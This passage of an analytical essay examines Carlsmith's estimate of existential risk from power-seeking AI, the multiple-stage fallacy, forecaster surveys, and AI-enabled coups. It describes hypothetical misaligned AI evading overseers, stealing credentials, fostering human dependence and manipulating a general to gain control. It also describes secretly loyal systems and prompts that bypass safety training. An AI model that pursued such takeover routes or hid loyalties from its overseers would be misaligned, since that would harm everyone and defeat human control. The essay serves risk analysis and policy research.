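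The first and third are mainly about capability, the second is about disposition, and the fourth is about human decisions, so the sceptics in this project doubted all three kinds of claim. Their doubts are consistent with Good Judgment's superforecasters being more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premise 3, because a system can seek power in unintended ways without having any goal that would lead it to kill everyone. Someone could expect many AI systems to steal credentials or evade their overseers, and so accept premise 3, while thinking that goals dangerous enough to cause extinction will be very rare.

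The expected dates fit this interpretation. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics apparently expected humans to stay in control for several centuries after powerful AI arrived. Some argued that physical abilities would still matter, or that AI would leave a long tail of tasks that needed people.

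The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Still, the groups may agree more about long-term risk than their estimates for 2070 indicate. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

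The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several steps, which makes the dispute harder to settle by improving a six-step argument.

### Other surveys of the separate premises

A third set of answers comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 contest essay. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions were based on Carlsmith's premises but left out the 2070 deadline. The experts and non-experts gave similar answers except on whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already gained some resources. The non-experts put the chance of failure at about one in two, while the experts put it at three in four.

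That difference explained almost all the gap between the two groups' totals. It closely matches premise 5, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ most. Bates argues that researchers have neglected this question and that its answer would be the best early sign of whether the risk is high or low.

His survey has some weaknesses. The respondents decided for themselves whether they were experts, and people who already find AI alarming are more likely to become experts in it. Some respondents also understood "alignment" differently, and the questions left unclear whether to assume no other catastrophe would happen first.

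All of these surveys date from 2023 or earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey covers when AGI will arrive, a question closest to premise 1. A new survey would be more useful if it split premise 5 into separate questions about what AI systems could do against determined resistance and whether people would resist in time. Researchers could also ask the eleven sceptics from the adversarial collaboration whether the incidents of 2026 have changed their minds.

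## Whether splitting the argument into stages lowers the estimate

Splitting premise 5 into separate questions would help show what forecasters disagree about, but it might also lower their overall estimates. A forecaster who gives premise 5 a probability of 40% would have to give about 63% to each of two equally likely halves to stay consistent. If she is unsure about both and says 50% each time, her 40% becomes 25%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

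Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares and Kokotajlo both think it makes estimates like Carlsmith's 5% too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will tend towards a total probability of $1/2^n$. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided the argument.

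### What can go wrong when people multiply

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid way to calculate the chance that several things all happen. The objection is to the numbers people multiply and to the catastrophes the product leaves out.

One mistake is to judge a later premise without really supposing that the earlier ones came true. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

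Silver may still have been right that the nomination was unlikely in advance. According to Yudkowsky in *the multiple stage fallacy*, Silver probably erred by judging the last stages using the beliefs he held in August, instead of imagining what he would believe after seeing Trump win for months. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know about this mistake find it hard to change their beliefs enough in response to purely hypothetical events.

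Carlsmith may have had the same difficulty with premise 5, where he has to imagine that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In his replies to Soares, he says he has been thinking about revising that credence, because the worlds with such damage may overlap more with those where humans lose control. Raising it from 40% to 60% would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

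People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. To be 90% sure of a conclusion with six premises, someone has to be about 98% sure of each premise on average. A cautious person who never goes above 90% on any premise can't get above 53% for the conclusion, however strong the evidence is.

Several premises can also share a common cause, so that if one comes true, the others become more likely. Soares thinks that if the first one or two stages someone predicted come true, that person probably understood something important, and the later stages deserve more confidence too.

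Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. Soares mainly has in mind systems that escape without ever looking good enough to deploy. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for such cases is between a sixth and just over a quarter of his total risk. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said only that he didn't think they made up more than about half. If they made up half, his total would be about 10%. He expects most such cases to bypass premise 2 or 3, since nearly any AI takeover scenario includes trillion-dollar damage and human disempowerment.

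### Gaps between products and direct estimates

If splitting the argument lowers people's estimates, their products should be lower than the totals they would give directly. Some forecasters provided both, or something close to both:

| Forecaster | Product of six credences | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77% from three premises |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | He would have guessed a couple of per cent |
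| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |

All four gaps are in the direction Soares predicts. Most other reviewers' totals match their products, but those reviewers may have calculated their totals by multiplying.

Soares calculated his six-premise figure to test his own objection. About half of the drop from 77% to 69% comes from premises 4 and 5. He gave each of them 95%, the same as the single premise that replaces them in the shorter version. To be consistent, he would have needed to give each about 97.5%, but he was rounding to the nearest 5%. Rounding matters more with more stages, particularly for someone whose credences are close to 100%.

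Kokotajlo's gap is harder to explain by rounding. If he keeps his 77% for premise 1 and wants a total of 65%, his other five credences have to average almost 97%, but he gave premise 3 only 75%. So he must either think several of his credences are too low or expect many catastrophes that happen even if some of the premises are false.

Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, although he is one of the least worried reviewers. He thought having so many stages might have biased him downwards. But his surprise doesn't show which number was wrong, since his first guess could have been too high.

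The superforecasters' gap might not involve a mistake by anyone, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Ben | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three multiply correctly, and their median total is 10%. Someone who multiplies the two medians gets 1%.

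The difference can also go the other way. Nine of Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave credences for all six premises. Multiplying the median credence for each premise gives 9.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own credences and then taking the median gives 3.5%.

Good Judgment also asked each superforecaster whether the product of their own credences differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. This is a much better test of the bias than comparing group medians, because both numbers come from the same person.

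These gaps are all much smaller than the fifteenfold gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Soares says that a difference that large implies real disagreement about AI, and most of his comments are about that disagreement.

### When one cause affects several premises

Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent at handling AI. In a competent world, developers learn to align their systems sooner, companies respond to small failures, and governments act before a large failure spreads. These invented credences have the same averages as Carlsmith's:

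| Premise | Competent world | Incompetent world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| All three | 0.8% | 37.8% | 19.3% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10.4%, a little over half of the correct answer. Multiplying each figure by Carlsmith's credences for the other three premises gives a total of 9.5% with the correct answer and 5.1% with the averages.

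The averages are too low because they ignore what the earlier premises reveal about the world. If premise 3 comes true, the chance that the world is incompetent rises from 50% to 75%, so premise 4 should get about 78% instead of 65%. If premise 4 comes true as well, the chance of incompetence rises to 87%, and premise 5 should get about 62%. Then

$$0.40 \times 0.775 \times 0.623 \approx 19.3\%.$$

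The chain of premises gives the right answer if each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, as Carlsmith intends his to be. This example shows how far off he would be if he had instead pictured a world of average competence at each stage, but it doesn't show that he did.

Nine reviewers gave a credence for every premise. Averaging their credences for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's credences first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, twice as much. The second figure is higher because reviewers who find one premise likely tend to find others likely too. Kokotajlo and Lifland together account for almost three-quarters of the sum of the nine products.

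This matters to a reader who thinks each of the nine reviewers is equally likely to be right. Their average probability for premise 5 is 53%. But if premises 1 to 4 came true, the reader should trust the reviewers who had expected this more than those who hadn't, and her credence in premise 5 should be about 74%.

Carlsmith agrees that something could link the premises in this way, and suggests a fast take-off, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he sees little connection between how easy alignment is and how well society responds to the danger. He is probably right that neither causes the other, though discovering that alignment is very hard would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's other views, including his pessimism about society.

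### Listing what survival requires

Soares thinks the best way to counter the bias is to list the conditions for the opposite conclusion in the same way. For example, humanity might survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5%. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own, to show that middling credences can make survival look unlikely just as easily as they can make catastrophe look unlikely.

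Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he doubts that survival requires all three conditions. People might align AI systems in less than 20 years, for instance, or a less competent research community might manage if the problem were easy. Suppose that meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and that humanity has a 50% chance otherwise. The total chance of survival is then

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.50 \approx 61\%.$$

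The result depends heavily on that 50%. If it were 20%, the total would be 38%. The chance of surviving when a listed condition fails therefore matters as much here as the chance of catastrophe when a premise is false does in Carlsmith's argument.

Lifland proposes something similar, based on what board-game players call win conditions. These are positions from which a player feels confident of winning, even if the game is far from over. He wants forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a state where an existential catastrophe from AI is extremely unlikely. For example, the main developers might agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to stop anyone from building dangerous ones, and spend the extra time on alignment research.

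This would also answer his complaint that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to overlook how many developers might build a dangerous system. If the world cannot reliably stop all of them, very high credence in some premises may be justified, even though it feels overconfident.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of a nearly ideal future depends on many things outside his report, such as misuse of AI and risks from other technologies. He agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that forecasters could ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

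This narrower question is useful partly because of the 2070 deadline. Someone might give a 5% chance to catastrophe by then and a 30% chance to reaching a lasting safe state. The 5% figure alone wouldn't show the remaining 65% chance that humanity is still in danger in 2070.

### Carlsmith's defence

Carlsmith acknowledges that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, that adding premises may lower the overall estimate, and that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. But he points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Some events do require many things to happen. His example, in the replies to Soares, is winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Describing this as a single event shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of its probability.

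He thinks a good argument has as many stages as the subject requires. If one factor affects several stages, he would make it a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that might mean asking whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, then adding the chance that Trump would win even if he wasn't.

To check his total, Carlsmith used his three-premise version of the argument, which also gives about 5%. This is some evidence against Soares's suspicion, since Carlsmith's total didn't move towards 12.5% when he used half as many premises. But he was used to thinking with six premises, and he tried to keep his numbers consistent. He says the exercise probably doesn't do much to prevent bias. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

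He also restated both versions as claims that things will go well. In the shorter one, he gives 35% to APS systems not being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, he gives 65% to safe ones not being much harder to build, and if they are much harder, 80% to avoiding catastrophe anyway. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

$$0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.65 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.80 \approx 95\%.$$

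The longer version also gives about 95%. Soares objects that this can't reveal the bias, because any one of the positive claims is enough for safety. Someone who gave 50% to every claim would get an 87.5% chance of safety from three claims and 98.4% from six. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version to address a different problem. People may give low probabilities to whatever claim they see because scepticism seems virtuous. The positive version is a reasonable check for that, but the reply doesn't answer Soares's objection.

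### How an estimate can come out too high

An estimate made without stages can be biased too. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of each one and don't lower it enough. A detailed story about an AI takeover may therefore seem more likely than it is. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said that good forecasters often break geopolitical questions into steps for this reason. People who hear about a clash between two countries overestimate the chance of war until they consider what else would have to happen first.

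A short argument may also leave steps unstated. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can easily be read as an argument with several steps, including a fast take-off and one system gaining a decisive advantage. Bostrom doesn't give these steps probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely he thinks the conclusion is.

Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, much as listing many requirements can lower it. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the opposite of the multi-stage fallacy. Suppose someone gives each of eight independent routes a seemingly modest 10% chance. The chance of at least one is then 57%, but if each route's true chance is 2%, the correct figure is 15%. Correcting Carlsmith's total by adding every scenario that bypasses his premises risks inflating it in this way.

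Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about what probability to start from. One said that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that it won't happen, which seemed far too confident. Another replied that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen, so the only reason to take this one seriously is an argument that it will, and that argument has several steps that could fail. But the second participant also thought that listing steps works badly when they share a cause, and recommended reasoning about the cause directly.

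### What to check a staged estimate against

Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls multiplying through a list of stages "a doomed methodology". Without separate credences, nobody could have seen that the superforecasters doubt premise 5 much more than premise 3. Separate premises also help forecasters learn from events, since a harmful failure that people contain should change their view of some premises more than others. The product of the credences is less trustworthy, especially when most of them are near 50% and the same facts affect several of them.

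The simplest check is to estimate the conclusion directly before multiplying the premises, and then explain any gap between the two results. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's six credences, which multiply to about 5%, but directly estimates the risk at 20%. She could reach 20% by raising premise 3 to 75%, premise 4 to 80% and premise 5 to 68%, or by naming catastrophes outside the premises that add about 15 percentage points. If she doesn't believe the higher credences or the additional risk, she should lower her direct estimate.

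Someone estimating the risk should also work out the chance of avoiding catastrophe, by listing what would make the world safe and how likely each part is. If one method gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other gives 60%, finding the assumption that differs, such as whether humanity could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, would help more than averaging the two.

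## People who use AI to seize power

Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned AI, even after he adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises. It excludes all cases where AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways", such as a general using thousands of obedient AI-controlled drones to arrest the government. Yet a human-directed power seizure, in which a person or group uses obedient AI systems to take over, could leave nearly everyone as powerless as a takeover by the AI systems themselves.

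### The words that exclude it

Premise 3 is about systems that would seek power "in unintended ways (because of problems with their objectives)", and premise 4 repeats both conditions. The general's drones meet neither condition, because he intends the takeover and the drones have the objectives he wants. Premise 5 is about "some of this power-seeking", so it doesn't cover the case either. If the general and a hundred followers ended up ruling the world, nearly all of humanity would be disempowered, but premise 5 could still be false.

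Carlsmith recognises that designers may have bad intentions, but he works on the narrower problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend, rather than the broad problem of making AI go well. He says he would feel substantially better if people could solve the simplest version of the narrower problem, aligning a single system with a single person. He also assumes that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie, steal money or harm humans, which is reasonable for a company selling an assistant but not for someone planning a coup.

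It is possible to write a parallel argument for human-directed seizures:

| Carlsmith's premise | Counterpart for a human-directed seizure |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | AI can do the work for which a coup normally needs people |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | Someone with access to such AI wants much more power |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | The AI obeys that person |
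| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | The person tries to take over and gains a lot of power |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | Nobody stops the attempt, and the new regime spreads worldwide and lasts |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | The regime destroys most of the future's value |

The capability claims apply almost unchanged when people use AI to seize power, but claims about human ambition replace those about AI motivation. There is much better evidence for human ambition than for instrumental convergence, because people have attempted coups throughout history. AI obedience, which helps keep people safe in Carlsmith's argument, is one of the conditions for disaster here.

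A human-directed seizure may not need APS systems, because the person in charge can do the planning. A program that found flaws in military networks would be very useful to a plotter even if it had no goals of its own. So doubting premise 2 because companies could rely on specialised tools is not a reason to dismiss this risk. A head of state would also start with the money, computers and legal authority that a misaligned AI would have to acquire.

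The later steps are harder in some ways. Taking over one country is much easier than taking over the world, and dictators eventually die. It is also less clear that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes, when discussing how to define the term, that a totalitarian regime could still choose a very good future but might be extremely unlikely to. A permanent dictatorship might therefore not count if the term means that good futures have become impossible, but it probably would if the term means that they have become very unlikely.

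### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the main case for treating this as a separate risk. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

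In the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, they point out that even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and any of them may refuse an order or warn someone. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, and real plotters choose their associates carefully, but the example shows how AI could make coups more likely even if nobody became more ambitious.

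This matters most if, as Forethought warns, leaders make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Some soldiers may refuse an order that others obey, but thousands of copies of one AI model are likely to respond in much the same way. The whole force may refuse an illegal order if developers have successfully trained the model to do so, but perhaps none of the copies will if a leader has removed that training.

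An AI system's loyalties could also be secret. It might obey a government for years while remaining loyal to the person who arranged its training. The government could then put it in charge of weapons or computer networks without knowing whose orders the system would follow in a crisis.

A plotter might not need a disloyal system. Davidson and colleagues also worry about senior officials who have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. Their opponents would have only weaker systems, so rivalry between AI systems would do little to contain the officials.

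In an interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson also describes several forms a takeover could take. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, perhaps without any single illegal act that would prompt people to resist.

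Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A government that uses AI systems from several suppliers would have to make sure that no single system could seize power without the others. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of providing a system that is secretly loyal to a plotter. If the plotter needs at least two loyal systems, the chance of having enough is about 0.7%. If one is enough, the chance is about 14%, which is worse than the 5% chance with a single supplier.

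Several of these safeguards also have to bind the leaders of AI projects and governments, who are the most likely to try to seize power. A company's rule against misuse offers little protection if the chief executive can suspend it. Audits would be more useful if outsiders did them and the executive couldn't choose what the auditors saw.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose an AI company's chief executive has an engineer train a system to be loyal to him, without the board, the rest of the staff or the customers knowing. Whether the system's later power-seeking is "unintended" depends on whose intentions count, because the executive intended it but the company as a whole did not. Carlsmith leaves intention vague, so his wording doesn't settle the case. It makes more sense to treat this as a human-directed seizure, because the system is doing what the person who shaped its objectives wanted.

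To the board, though, the problem looks much like misalignment, because the system passes its tests and then acts against the company. An audit that could reveal a hidden loyalty to the executive might also reveal a hidden goal that nobody intended, so research on such audits could reduce both risks.

If thieves steal a well-behaved system and retrain it to obey them, they change its weights. Carlsmith doesn't count such changes as inputs, so the theft doesn't show that the original system was misaligned. The thieves are now in effect its designers, and if it helps them seize power, it is doing what they intended.

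The answer may be different if the thieves leave the weights alone and find a prompt that gets around the system's safety training. A prompt is an input, and if it leads the system to seek power in ways its original designers didn't intend, because its commitment to avoiding harm was too weak, premise 4 arguably applies. If the prompt merely convinces the system that it is helping the police, the system has made a factual mistake. The victims might see no difference between these cases, but only the first would clearly count toward Carlsmith's total.

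People could also hand power to AI willingly. Levinstein thought Carlsmith should have paid more attention to this possibility. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover a transfer that people choose collectively and with a good understanding of what they are doing, and such a transfer might not be a catastrophe. On Tarsney's view, refusing one could even be a mistake.

Many transfers would be less deliberate. A company might let AI make its decisions because its competitors do, and a government might let AI make its army's decisions for the same reason. Each choice could be voluntary even if nobody chose the overall result. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argues in another interview with Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. If AI can do that work, people will have less leverage to take back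 what they have given up.

If all the AI systems did what their owners asked, premise 4 would be false even though humans had lost control. If the systems had deceived people into depending on them, the premise could be true, since Carlsmith lists increasing human reliance among his examples of power-seeking. So classifying a voluntary transfer of control depends on whether AI systems worked to bring it about in ways their designers didn't intend.

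A misaligned AI might also work through a human ally. Carlsmith suggests that it could support particular politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. Suppose a general thinks he is using an AI to seize power, but the AI is helping him because it expects him to give it control of the army, after which few people could restrain it. Carlsmith's argument covers this case, even if the general gave every order himself, because the AI is pursuing its own unintended goal. An observer might not be able to distinguish this from an ordinary coup until the general tried to switch the AI off.

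### Whether misuse would also prompt correction

The anonymous computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report objected that it neglects how catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment are correlated. Human misuse might provide warning shots that lead to corrections. For example, if criminals used AI agents to shut down a country's banks, the government might require companies to monitor all powerful agents. That monitoring could later catch an agent stealing money for its own purposes.

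This is a good objection to any estimate of premise 4 that considers only warnings from misaligned systems. People can misuse AI before any system develops bad objectives, so misuse may provide warnings earlier. The probability of good warnings in Nanda's proposed step for warning shots should therefore include warnings from both misuse and misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, identify policies that could plausibly reduce both risks. Slowing a race between companies or states would give everyone more time to be careful. Outside evaluators could assess systems before release, and clearer liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They think policies like these usually move the two risks in the same direction.

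But some responses to misuse, such as checking customers' identities, would do little to stop a misaligned system from acting on its own. After a terrorist attack, a government might also restrict advanced AI to its own agencies, which would keep the technology from terrorists but give officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The two risks can also rise together, since a company that neglects security may neglect alignment too.

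### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI would, by definition, try to do whatever its operators want. People with a near-monopoly on such systems could therefore have far more power than any present technology gives them. If so, successfully aligning AI would reduce the risk that it takes over but increase the risk that its operators use it to seize power.

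Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that there is probably a trade-off but deny that it follows from the meaning of "alignment". Whether there is one depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with one company can ignore everyone else's interests, whereas one aligned with all beings whose interests matter morally could not. Developers might also build systems whose limited goals give them little reason to take over and make them of little use to a dictator.

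They think the trade-off arises in practice because of how alignment techniques work. Misusing a system that doesn't reliably follow anyone's instructions would be very difficult. A plotter needs a system that can carry out a long plan as intended, and alignment research makes systems more predictable and useful. The same techniques can also give a system different goals from the ones its first developers chose:

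| Technique | How it changes behaviour | What someone needs in order to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Rewards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Permission to retrain the model, or a copy of its weights |
| Representation engineering | Alters the network's internal activity, for example to make it more or less honest | Access to the model's internal workings |

Companies also use feedback to train their models to refuse harmful requests, which should reduce misuse. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that users keep finding prompts that get around these refusals, and that a small amount of retraining can remove them. A system could then be aligned well enough for a plotter to use and still fail to refuse him. The risk of misuse might therefore rise as alignment improves from poor to moderate, and fall again if refusals become very hard to remove.

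The risk of misuse also depends on whether an AI's goals can change. If an AI always adopts its operator's current wishes, someone plotting to seize power could use it for a plan that takes years, revising the instructions along the way. An AI with fixed goals would be harder to redirect, but also harder to correct if those goals turned out to be wrong. Safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them, but a thief or dictator could exploit this property.

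The trade-off looks less severe under Carlsmith's definitions. Full PS-alignment doesn't require a system to obey every order, so a system that refused to help with a coup and took no further action would still meet the standard. The trade-off is therefore strongest for intent alignment, which requires a system to try to do what a particular person wants.

However, refusing may not always be enough. If the AI locked the president out of his computers to stop a coup, it would be taking power from him, perhaps in a way its designers never intended. Developers who want AI systems to resist coups have to decide how far that resistance may go. A system with broad permission to resist its operators could use that permission when it was wrong about their plans or had bad goals of its own.

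Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques. They don't recommend abandoning alignment, since a technique that increases misuse may still be worth using if it reduces the danger from misaligned AI by more. They favour work on ways to contain untrusted systems and on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. But robustness can also make bad goals permanent, because a system that nobody can redirect will keep the goals it started with.

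### Why the two probabilities can't simply be added

It is tempting to estimate the risk of human-directed seizures separately and add it to Carlsmith's 5%. If $M$ is a catastrophe from misaligned AI and $H$ is a catastrophe from a human-directed seizure, the chance of at least one is

$$P(M \text{ or } H) = P(M) + P(H) - P(M \text{ and } H).$$

Adding the two estimates leaves out the last term, which may not be small if they share scenarios. For example, *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse. Carlsmith already includes cases where a company knowingly deploys a dangerous system and loses control of it, so adding the estimates would count those cases twice.

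Estimates may also assume that no other catastrophe happens first. Suppose $M$ and $H$ each have a 40% chance on that assumption and are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one is then 64%, rather than the 80% you would get by adding the two estimates.

They probably aren't independent, because both depend on how well people can control what AI systems want. In this invented example, every catastrophe belongs in only one row:

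| Outcome | If developers can control AI objectives | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 2% | 20% |
| People take over and stay in control | 12% | 3% |
| Neither | 86% | 77% |

If there is a 60% chance that developers can control AI objectives, the total risk is 17.6%. If research raises that chance to 80%, the risk from misaligned AI falls by 3.6 percentage points, from 9.2% to 5.6%, but the risk from people rises from 8.4% to 10.2%. The total falls by only 1.8 points, so someone who looked only at misaligned AI would overestimate the research's benefit by a factor of two. If the 12% in the table were above 21%, the research would increase the total risk.

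A joint estimate also needs to cover coups that go wrong. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them. The reader added that if AI systems seized a country and then handed power to the person who ordered it, that would be evidence that alignment was working. An attempted coup should therefore raise our estimate of the danger from misaligned AI, while a successful one that clearly left the plotters in control should lower it somewhat.

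Forecasters could give separate probabilities to a takeover by misaligned AI without a human plot, a coup whose leaders keep control, a coup whose leaders lose control to their AI, and a voluntary transfer of power that turns out badly. They would need the same deadline and definition of catastrophe for all four, because a coup in a single country is much less severe than the disempowerment of nearly all humanity. They should also say how each probability would change if alignment proved easy.

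None of Carlsmith's reviewers published such a breakdown. Lifland came closest. His estimate for catastrophe from AI by any route is 5 to 10 percentage points above his estimate for Carlsmith's scenario. That gap also includes misaligned AI that bypasses one of the six premises, so his estimate for human-directed seizures alone would presumably be lower.
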